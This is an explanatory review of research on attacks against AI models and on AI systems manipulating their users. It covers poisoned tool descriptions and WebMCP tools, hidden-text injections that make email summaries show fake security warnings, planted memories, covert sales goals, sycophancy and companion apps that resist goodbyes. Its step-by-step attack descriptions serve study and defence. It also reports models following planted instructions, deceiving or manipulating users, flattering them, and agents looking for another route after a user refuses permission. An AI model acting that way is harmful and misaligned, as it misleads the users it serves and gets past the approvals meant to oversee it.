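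The scanner also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions from public servers, a false alarm rate of 7.2%. Six of the nine mentioned another tool from the same supplier, as helpful descriptions often do. At that rate, an operator with 30 tools should expect about two false alarms. That is tolerable if someone reviews the flagged tools once, when installing them, but much less so if an automatic system blocks them.

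An attacker can also test a description against a scanner before publishing it. Li and colleagues showed that automated rewording can make implicit poisoning more effective and harder for detectors to spot.

### Pinning, signing and layered defences

Invariant Labs and Trail of Bits recommended checking whether a description has changed. In this check, called pinning, the client computes a short fingerprint of the description when the user first approves the tool, and compares it with a new one at each later connection. If even one character has changed, the fingerprints won't match, and the client can refuse the tool or ask for approval again. Pinning would detect a sentence that the flight-search firm added after six months, but not one that was there on the first day. Honest suppliers also improve their descriptions, so someone still has to read the changes.

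The supplier can also sign the description with a secret key, and the client then checks the signature to confirm who wrote the text and that nobody altered it on the way. This protects the supplier and its users from tampering by outsiders, but it doesn't protect users from a dishonest supplier, who can sign a poisoned description too.

*Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2025) describes signing as one of three layers of defence. The second is a separate language model that vets tool descriptions before the assistant's model sees them, and the third is fixed rules that block risky calls. The researchers tested these defences on three models, using mildly manipulated descriptions, such as one for a document search that also encouraged the assistant to prioritise information about employees.

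| Defence | Unsafe calls | False alarms | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 7% | 4.8 s |
| Signed descriptions | 29% | 9% | 5.1 s |
| Fixed rules | 27% | 14% | 5.5 s |
| Vetting by a second model | 22% | 19% | 5.9 s |
| All three | 15% | 22% | 6.5 s |

Vetting provides most of the protection and causes most of the false alarms. With all three layers, unsafe calls fell by more than half, but in a related test the share of tasks completed dropped from 93.5% to 78.4%. Many operators would find that drop hard to accept. Jamshidi and colleagues give two different false alarm rates for vetting alone on what looks like the same attack, 18.8% and 28.2%, so the true rate is uncertain.

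False alarms are hard to avoid when the attacks are this mild. The same researchers collected 420 descriptions from public examples and found wording they considered risky in about a quarter of them, such as references to user context or vague promises of better accuracy. A supplier who writes "includes relevant user context" may be planning to steal data or just describing the product.

### Web pages that offer tools

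Pinning is meant for tools whose descriptions should stay the same, which is not the case with WebMCP. This newer protocol lets a web page offer tools directly to a visiting assistant, which can then call a "checkout" tool instead of working out which buttons to press. The page can add, remove and change its tools while the assistant is using it. Most commercial pages also run scripts from other companies, such as those that show advertisements.

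*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker controls one of these scripts. It tests GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four kinds of task, from searching for articles to updating a computer's graphics driver. It counts an attack as successful if the assistant calls a malicious tool and task data reaches the attacker.

| Attack | Success | Task completed |
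|---|---|---|
| Replace a genuine tool during the visit | 94% | 18% |
| Claim a genuine tool's name before the page does | 100% | 17% |
| Describe an extra tool as a required step | 59% | 81% |
| Bury that claim in a 1,203-word description | 36% | 85% |
| Combine both approaches | 61% | 85% |

Replacing a tool almost always worked but usually broke the task, and a user whose checkout fails may become suspicious. Posing as a required step worked less often but left the task intact in about four out of five runs, with no sign that anything was wrong. The very long description never redirected Claude Opus 4.6 in 40 runs, but it redirected Gemini 2.5 Flash 72% of the time.

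Both approaches depend on timing. A tool that posed as a required step succeeded 82% of the time when it appeared early in the task and 28% of the time when it appeared just before the final action. A replacement tool did not work once the assistant had called the genuine one.

Labels were nearly as effective as descriptions at redirecting the assistant. In a separate test, an extra tool with neutral wording was never called. When Lee and colleagues changed only its label, to say that the tool just reads data, the average success rate rose to 87%. Under the Model Context Protocol, clients should treat such labels as untrusted, and this result shows why they should not let unverified labels influence which tool the model chooses.

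An attacker who controls a script on a page can already read and alter much of what is on it, even without an assistant. An assistant adds to the danger because it may hold information from outside the page. A shopper's browser might show a shop only a cart and a delivery address, but an assistant that has just read the shopper's email could also pass on information from it. Lee and colleagues propose tying each tool to the script that created it, limiting what data third-party tools can receive, and logging every tool a page adds or changes.

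## How a manipulated assistant misleads its user

Tests of tool poisoning mostly record what the assistant does, but many attacks also need the user to do something, such as click "approve", ring the number in a false warning, or take the assistant's advice about which supplier to use. The attacker's text reaches the user through a product they trust, usually with no sign of who wrote it.

### What an approval window shows

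Many assistants ask the user for permission before using a tool. The permission window typically shows the tool's name and the inputs the model chose, but not the text that led the model to choose them. For example, if a flight search tool collects passport numbers, a user who reads the window could spot the number, provided the window shows the whole input.

In November 2025, Huang and colleagues tested how seven MCP clients handle poisoned tools, using "client" to mean the whole application rather than just the component that connects to a server. They connected each client to a malicious server on their own machine and made harmless requests, such as adding 12 and 12. Four poisoned tools tried to read private files, keep a log of the user's requests, create a link with a disguised destination, and have the assistant download and run a script. The researchers rated a result "safe" if something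 prevented the attack, "partial" if the attack ran with warnings or limits, and "unsafe" if the attack finished undetected.

| Client | Private files | Logging | Disguised link | Script | Inputs visible to user | Checks descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe | Partly | No |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Little | No |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Mostly | Partly |
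| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe | Partly | No |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe | Partly | Partly |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe | Partly | No |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial | Little | No |

Five of the seven clients accepted tool descriptions without scanning them for suspicious content (static checking). Users of those five depended mainly on the model refusing to cooperate and on their own reading of the approval window.

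In the file test, which closely copied Invariant Labs' demonstration with the adding tool, Cursor again sent off private files without showing the user the extra input. A user who saw the full call might have wondered why addition needed a third input. Even Cline, which has the best rating for visibility, makes users scroll sideways to see long values, according to Huang and colleagues. By their own definition, it should have received only a middle rating.

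The ranking of clients is less certain than it appears in the table. Huang and colleagues argue that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but they didn't hold the model constant. Claude Desktop, Continue and Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cline ran it alongside a second model, and the other three didn't use it. Three clients blocked the file attack, which the researchers themselves attribute to refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Shaikh and Montaruli found that the model matters more, although they tested frameworks rather than finished applications. The client probably makes some difference, because Claude Desktop blocked the attack and Claude Code, with the same model, only limited it.

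Two of the paper's conclusions are also hard to reconcile with its results. It gives Claude Desktop an attack success rate of 0% despite the partial result for logging, and it names Cline as one of the two most secure clients even though Cline ran the downloaded script. That failure may be less serious than it looks, since Cline ran the script only "when explicitly instructed". All of these results are for versions now about a year old.

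### Choosing which tools to trust

Someone has to decide which servers to connect before any approval window appears. Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied this decision in *Beyond the Protocol* with 20 participants, mostly developers, researchers or students. They asked each participant to choose servers for a travel-planning assistant from a mock marketplace of 13 MCP servers, four of which were malicious.

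Fifteen of the 20 participants chose at least one malicious server. They picked about three servers each, and someone picking three of the 13 at random would include a malicious one 71% of the time. The result therefore shows that people failed to avoid the malicious servers, but not that they found them especially attractive. One participant reported paying more attention to what the servers did.

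The researchers then revealed that four of the servers were malicious and asked participants to find them. One person found all four, and eight found none. The average was 1.15, about what someone would get by naming four servers at random, though the paper doesn't report how many each person named. The six participants with a security background averaged 2.2, and the other fourteen averaged 0.7. Most participants looked at the servers' source code, which few ordinary users would do, so the general public would probably do worse.

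Marketplace labels may not help much. Song and colleagues submitted a server to three real marketplaces, with documentation stating that it simulated malicious behaviour. All three accepted it, and one labelled it "safe to use". The server did nothing harmful, and the researchers later removed it. At least 14 of the 20 participants said that star ratings, verification badges and similar assurances made them more trusting.

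### Why people stop reading

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to permission requests after seeing many of them. Nine participants in Song and colleagues' study admitted that they no longer checked the details after the first few uses, and five habitually turned on automatic approval. An assistant can call dozens of tools within minutes, and nearly all of those calls are harmless, so a user who reads every request rarely finds a harmful one.

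Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts are probably for routine commands that deserve approval, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. A test in which people reviewed commands that included dangerous ones provides better evidence. Reviewers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to Hyrax, which published an account of Anthropic's results. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands, with no decline over the session.

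Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used these results to justify making automatic review the default, a change that also lets its product work longer without interruption. People may also be more careful with their own files than in a test. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too large for either point to explain.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. A likely reason is that a plan gives people a real choice about their own work, while a single command often means little to them. Laziness can't be the whole explanation for the 97%, because a plan takes more effort to read than a permission prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31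 the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a prompt may show a short command that starts a program but not what the program will do.

Clicking "deny" doesn't always stop the assistant either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents are designed to look for another route when a user refuses permission. A user who won't let the assistant open a password file may have meant that it should not use the password at all, but the window offers no way to say so. The study also warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may only reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to finish the job.

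These studies show that approval is a weak safeguard, but none of them documents a real attacker who profited from this weakness. Huang and colleagues cite the nearest evidence, a survey of 1,899 open-source MCP servers that found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of them. Harmless tool descriptions can also look suspicious, so the figure doesn't establish how many suppliers meant harm or whether any user lost anything.

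### False warnings in email summaries

An approval window at least invites suspicion. A summary doesn't, because people ask for one in order to avoid reading the original.

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, July 2025) describes a flaw in the email summaries that Google's Gemini assistant writes for business users. Another researcher had reported the flaw to 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that rewards people for finding flaws in AI products.

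1. The attacker sends an email that contains an instruction formatted so that the recipient can't see it.
2. The recipient opens the email, which looks ordinary, and asks Gemini to summarise it.
3. Gemini reads the hidden text along with the rest and follows the instruction.
4. The summary ends with a warning that the recipient's password has been stolen and a phone number to call.

The warning appears to come from Google. The email needs no link or attachment, which spam filters and cautious users tend to look for. Anyone who calls the number reaches the attacker, who can then ask for the real password. 0DIN rated the risk as moderate because an attacker could send the email to huge numbers of people but would still need each of them to act.

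A careful user could have noticed that a warning about their password had nothing to do with an email about a meeting. Checking the email would also have helped, since its visible text didn't contain the warning. But a user who doesn't know that emails can contain hidden text might take that as proof that the warning came from Google.

Google said it keeps training its models to ignore malicious instructions and that Gemini removes suspicious links from summaries, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025). Removing links wouldn't have stopped the demonstration, which used a phone number. Figueroa suggested also scanning summaries for phone numbers and urgent security language. Tom's Guide reported that some of Google's defences had yet to be released and that the company had no evidence that anyone had used the technique in a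 real attack.

The problem extends beyond Google. Permiso, a security company, got Microsoft's Copilot to put believable fake security alerts in its email summaries. *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Permiso researcher Andi Ahmeti was struck less by Copilot following the instructions than by how much more convincing the text became in the assistant's own interface. This is plausible because people have had decades to learn to distrust strange emails but very little time to learn to distrust summaries of them. Still, it is one researcher's impression. An experiment could test it by showing people the same false warning in an email and in a summary, and counting how many believed it in each case.

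Positive Technologies' vulnerability record *PT-2026-24950 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+28* (2026) credits Ahmeti with finding a Copilot flaw that lets hidden text influence summaries. Microsoft has fixed the flaw and lists it as not exploited, according to STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026). Someone may still have used the technique unnoticed. A person who gave away a password over the phone might never connect the loss to a summary, and the summarized email would look innocent to anyone who checked it later.

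### Disguised links and altered answers

Text planted by an outsider can also end up in an ordinary answer. In Huang and colleagues' link test, the user asked for an account balance, and the poisoned tool description contained an instruction to print a "click here" link. Cursor printed the link, and the user couldn't see that it led to the attacker's site and included the account number in the address. Continue also printed the link but showed the real destination when the user hovered over it. Claude Desktop refused and warned the user.

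Gemini CLI and Claude Code are also rated "safe" on this test, but only because they run in a text terminal, where the researchers found no way to produce a disguised link. The rating therefore doesn't measure whether their models would have resisted the instruction.

An altered answer may show no sign of manipulation. Song and colleagues built a tool that looked up the price of a cryptocurrency, and in its description they put an instruction to report a figure 10% too low. The user gets a plausible number, with no link or urgent request to raise suspicion, and would find the error only by checking another source. Across five models, the study's tool poisoning attacks, including this one, succeeded 64% of the time, with rates ranging from 10% for Llama 3.1 70B to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers attributed Llama's low rate to its difficulty using tools, not to caution.

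These were early-2025 models, and newer ones may do better. But if the travel assistant reports that the cheapest flight to Lisbon costs 280 euros, the user will still probably believe it, especially since the price is under the 300-euro limit. Neither study offers evidence that criminals have altered answers in this way. Such evidence would be hard to find because a victim who has slightly overpaid has no obvious reason to complain.

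### Planted memories

Many assistants can save facts about a user and draw on them in later conversations, so someone who always wants an aisle seat doesn't have to repeat it. A sentence planted among those facts can also influence advice long after the user has forgotten where it came from.

Microsoft (2026) found businesses trying to exploit this, a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website, with a link that opens the visitor's assistant and fills in a request. The request includes the page summary the visitor expects, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this, it may favour the company in future answers.

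Training a model to rank the user's messages above text from web pages doesn't help when the planted request arrives in the box where the user types. The assistant then has little reason to treat the request as someone else's.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) incorrectly gives the figure as "over 50 companies", confusing the number of prompts with the number of companies. The number of companies could be higher than 31, because a search of email misses buttons whose links were never emailed.

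All of the companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Most of the prompts only told the assistant to treat the company as a trusted or authoritative source, but the most aggressive put whole paragraphs of advertising into the assistant's memory. Microsoft traced the trend to free, ready-made tools whose makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory". A marketing department could easily install one without thinking of it as an attack, much as a supplier might add "most effective" to a tool's description.

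This is much better evidence of real use than exists for false warnings in summaries, but it shows only attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the buttons, how many assistants saved the planted text, or whether any recommendation changed as a result. It did show that an assistant could store a made-up website as a trusted source. It also says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours previously reported in Copilot. Its most striking example, a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a button clicked weeks earlier, is hypothetical.

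Users have more chances to notice this kind of manipulation than the others. Hovering over the button shows the full link, including the request. After the user clicks, the request appears in the assistant's input box, although it may run before the user has read it. Later, the saved sentence should appear in the assistant's memory settings, where the user can delete it.

However, none of these signs appear in the biased advice itself. Suppose the travel assistant's user once clicked such a button on a hotel blog. Months later, the assistant recommends a hotel the blog promotes, and nothing in the conversation links the recommendation to that click. Microsoft suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give its sources. This may reveal the saved entry, but a language model can also give plausible reasons that weren't the real cause of its choice. The user also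 has to find the recommendation suspicious before thinking to ask.

Many of the companies' sites had comment sections or forums, and Microsoft warns that an assistant told to trust a site may give extra weight to what strangers post there. A hotel that only wanted its blog to bring in more bookings could therefore make it easier for someone else to mislead its readers' assistants.

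## How assistants sway the people who use them

An assistant can also push its user towards a choice because of its operator's instructions or a habit from training, without any outsider having planted anything. Users don't see the operator's instructions, so if the travel company instructs the assistant to promote high-commission flights, that goal is covert even when everything the assistant says about the flights is true.

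### An experiment with covert goals

Akbulut and colleagues studied covert goals in nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, personal finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). The 10,101 participants rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and rated their opinion again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups.

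- The control group read six cards whose arguments favoured one side.
- The "covert goal" group chatted for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google DeepMind model. Its instructions were to win the person over to one side, without inventing facts or deceiving anyone.
- The "ordered to manipulate" group chatted with the same model, which had a covert goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.

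Participants could then back their opinion with money. In the policy experiments, they could donate part of a $3 bonus, or a local equivalent, to a campaign group. In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, and could stake an extra dollar on their strategy. In health, they chose between a strong supplement with more drawbacks and a milder one, and could spend some of their bonus on a short trial. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements.

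The table shows how many people in each group did what the researchers were looking for. Only people who initially opposed the position could change sides. The others count as hardening their view if they moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal | Ordered to manipulate |
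|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides, finance | 35% | 62%* | 65%* |
| Changed sides, policy | 31% | 46%* | 49%* |
| Changed sides, health | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| Hardened view, finance | 17% | 42%* | 49%* |
| Hardened view, policy | 47% | 55%* | 56%* |
| Hardened view, health | 58% | 50%* | 59% |
| Committed money, finance | 52% | 60%* | 62%* |
| Committed money, policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money, health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

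The manipulating model evidently changed people's opinions more easily than their actions. Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in two groups. For changing sides, the ratios for the model relative to the cards were 3.44 in finance, 2.10 in policy and 1.42 in health. For committing money, they were 1.52, 1.25 and 1.16, and only the finance result was statistically significant. The model also got more people to sign a petition (39% and 40%, against 34% with the cards), but it had no clear effect on how many asked to speak to a financial or health adviser.

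The large effect in finance may partly reflect teaching. The researchers suggest that a conversation helped people understand technical details they would have skimmed on a card. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the study, reports that the model was least effective on health. That is true relative to the cards, but the health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like customer reviews. In absolute terms, the manipulating model changed more minds about supplements (55%) than about policy (49%). Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, which may be a side effect of its safety training.

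Results differed by country too. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in 5 of 12. On policy and health, Indian participants hardened their views less often but were more willing to sign up for something or pay. However, these comparisons combine people who read cards with people who talked to the model, and the study gives no separate effect sizes by country. The differences therefore don't prove that the model had more influence in one country than in another.

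### Why more manipulation did not mean more influence

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish propensity (how often a model uses manipulative tactics) from efficacy (how far people's beliefs or behaviour change). To measure propensity, they had another language model check every reply in the policy experiments for eight tactics, including false urgency, appeals to guilt and maligning an out-group. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the model given only a covert goal. Yet the two versions were about equally successful at changing people's minds on policy, and people donated at the same rate with both.

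One likely reason is that some tactics backfire. People were less likely to adopt the model's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. Fear and guilt were among its most common tactics, so their effect may have largely offset that of the tactics that persuaded people. These are correlations, though, and a model may appeal to fear because the person isn't convinced. Both versions also made ordinary arguments, which could have accounted for most of the persuasion.

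The count of tactics is rough, because the judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on difficult ones. Telling the assistant to manipulate people did make a difference on topics other than policy, most visibly in health, where the share of people who changed sides rose from 41% to 55%. The researchers didn't count tactics in the health and finance experiments, so it is unclear whether more manipulation explains those gains.

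A developer checking a model before release, as Google DeepMind does for a threshold in its safety framework, could count manipulative tactics much more cheaply than it could recruit thousands of people. On this evidence, though, it couldn't use the count to predict how many minds the model would change. Simulated users don't solve the problem either. When a language model played the participant, the rates of manipulative replies more than doubled, to 64.5% when the tested model was told to manipulate and 22.3% when it was given only a covert goal.

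The simulations, unlike the experiments with people, compared a model told only to help the user decide with one told to win the user over to one side. In the first case, 1.9% of replies contained a manipulative tactic. In the second, the rate was about twelve times as high, even though the instructions didn't mention manipulation. The travel company could therefore end up with a manipulative assistant just by telling it to sell.

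None of the human participants talked to a model that was open about its goal or had no goal. The study therefore shows that a model with a covert goal sometimes manipulates people and often changes their minds, but it can't show how often the manipulation caused the change. The researchers acknowledge this by calling their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy".

### Advertising in the assistant's answers

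An ordinary operator's most likely covert goal is to sell something. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive, using either a traditional search engine or an assistant built on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, without telling participants.

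When a search engine gave sponsored books better placement, 22.4% of participants chose one, barely more than the 20% expected if they had picked at random. When an assistant promoted the books in conversation, 61.2% chose one. Most participants noticed no steering, and fewer than 10% detected it when the model was told to conceal its intent.

Consumer protection often relies on labelling, but a "Sponsored" label didn't significantly reduce the effect. In a conversation, the advertisement consists of the reasons the assistant gives. People can learn from a label that someone paid for a recommendation, but not which of those reasons they would have heard anyway.

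The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average no worse than the rest, and a reader who ended up with one probably lost little. The same steering could cost users more if a travel assistant applied it to flights, where the most expensive tickets may pay the highest commission. Whether the advertising is manipulative depends on how the assistant does it. An accurate description of a sponsored book is close to rational persuasion, apart from the hidden motive. An assistant that follows an instruction to hide its intent is harder to defend, since users might weigh its advice differently if they knew that intent.

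### AI against professional persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with competitive and professional persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated it again. The partner was either a person or one of several leading models instructed to persuade by providing information. The researchers didn't tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

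The human persuaders had strong incentives, including a top prize of £1,000 for every group except the random members of the public. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They also chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
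| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional fundraisers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let 43 returning debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their results was small enough to be due to chance.

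AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion very closely.

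In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 fundraisers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, then decided how much of a real £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. The paper's claim that AI was "more than 3x" as effective is based on these increases, not on the total amounts given.

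In a persuasion test by Hackenburg and colleagues, models were instructed to use something close to rational persuasion, and they did. But many of their claims were wrong, though how many varied widely by model, and the inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as the accurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the model had made things up.

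El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation to include misrepresenting information, so some of these conversations probably counted as manipulation even though no one asked the model to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues' count of tactics could miss this entirely, because an ordinary false statement isn't among the eight they count. A user who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes can't check many of them, so volume can get past their judgement even when each message looks like a reasoned argument.

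### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of honesty. It requires no covert goal. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

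OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong with a model update. Besides praising people too much, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers on several measures and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the new measure and other changes together weakened the main measure, which had been keeping flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone.

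OpenAI's checks failed for different reasons. Its standard tests looked good because none of those required for a release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also looked good because they liked the new model, but such a trial can hardly detect flattery, since flattery makes users like a model more. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test and trial results were good.

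After the withdrawal, OpenAI changed its rules so that behaviour problems, including deception and personality, can block a release even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trials look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle changes. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these commitments.

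### Measuring flattery

Flattery is easiest to measure when a question has a right answer. Researchers tell the model that its correct answer is wrong and count how often it abandons that answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls this behavior "regressive sycophancy". Other tests count how often a model echoes the user's stated opinion on politics or philosophy.

Personal advice rarely has a right answer, so *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) builds on the idea of social sycophancy, meaning excessive protection of the user's good opinion of themselves. ELEPHANT, a benchmark for this, uses online posts whose readers judged the poster to be at fault in a dispute. Another model checks whether the assistant's reply validates the poster's feelings, avoids giving clear guidance, or accepts a questionable account of events. Accepting a questionable account is a plausible sign of flattery.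 A high score for validation alone is weak evidence of manipulation, because a friend who thinks you behaved badly might still begin by acknowledging that you are upset.

Researchers usually test models for sycophancy through the developer interface, where the standing instructions can differ from those in the public product. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gave models the same 1,000 posts through both and got different results, so an operator can't assume that a published score describes the assistant its customers will use.

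Some evidence also links flattery to harm. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites a March 2026 *Science* paper by Cheng and colleagues, "Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence". According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), another group found high rates of flattery in the chat logs of people who had suffered psychological harm. The logs alone can't show whether the flattery caused the harm, since a distressed person may also draw more reassurance from a chatbot.

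### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support from an AI character, and many earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user in 200 short conversations with each of six apps and said it was leaving at the end of each conversation.

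Replies were manipulative 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never replied manipulatively, and including it lowers the average to 31.2%. No real users took part in this test, although the paper's summary refers to "real farewells". The apps did generate the replies, but after only four exchanges, so the characters weren't responding to a long relationship.

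To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and then a button to end the conversation appeared. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Would stop using the app (0–100) |
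|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 s | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 s | 3.6 | 43 |
| Acts out grabbing the user's arm | 63 s | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 s | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 s | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 s | 0.9 | 70 |

Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained many of the extra messages after the other replies. People didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. Three-quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they were leaving, often politely. These replies fit the definition of manipulation well because they rely on people's manners or curiosity and give them no reason to stay.

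The hint was the most effective tactic and the one users minded least. It kept people for six times as long as a neutral farewell did and made them no more likely to abandon the app. A company that relied on complaints to find manipulative replies would find the grabbed arm and the pleading but miss the hint.

The harm from one goodbye is small. The hint kept people about 80 seconds longer, and asking "what is it?" is a natural response to someone who says they have one more thing to tell you. De Freitas and colleagues didn't test what happens when an app does this every evening for a year. The audit also can't show whether the companies asked for these replies or the models picked them up from fiction and users' ratings. Flourish's result at least shows that a companion app can operate without them.

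### DarkBench

In web design, a dark pattern is a feature that steers people into something they didn't intend, such as a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models from five companies for similar behaviour, using 660 prompts written to provoke it. Three of the models also judged all the answers.

| Behaviour | Average rate |
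|---|---|
| Changing the meaning of a text when summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| Fostering a false sense of friendship | 77% |
| Producing harmful content | 55% |
| Presenting itself as a person | 35% |
| Favouring its developer's products | 29% |
| Flattery | 13% |

Overall rates ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Models from the same company tended to have similar rates, which suggests that developers' training choices affect them.

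The prompts were designed to bring out the behaviour, so these figures don't describe everyday use. Producing harmful content on request isn't manipulation of the user. Kran and colleagues overstate their findings when they say that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, because a model's answers can't show what its designers intended. All 14 models are now old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

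The benchmark appeared in March 2025 and gave GPT-4o a flattery rate of 16%, far below its 84% rate for false friendship. A month later, OpenAI released the flattering update under the same name. A test result applies only to the version tested, and a developer can change a model's manner within a day without changing its name.

### Whether the effects last outside the laboratory

The main objection to the experimental evidence is that participants gave their answers minutes after the conversation, in a setting researchers had designed. Their opinions might drift back within days. Participants might also have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, or paid more attention than they would at home.

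Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026 to test whether the effects had faded. Among the 2,782 people who re-rated the policy proposals five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and those who had talked to the AI did not give detectably more than those who had talked to a fundraiser.

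About six-sevenths of the effect on opinions disappeared, so the objection is largely right about single conversations. The remaining effect is harder to explain as politeness towards the researchers, since few people would keep that up for months.

Fading matters less when someone acts straight away, because a donation to charity or a booked flight stands even if the enthusiasm is gone by the weekend. It also matters less if the conversations continue. Many people use an assistant every day, and one with a covert goal could renew its influence each time. Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversations as a subject for future work, so there is not yet a good estimate of whether the effects add up.

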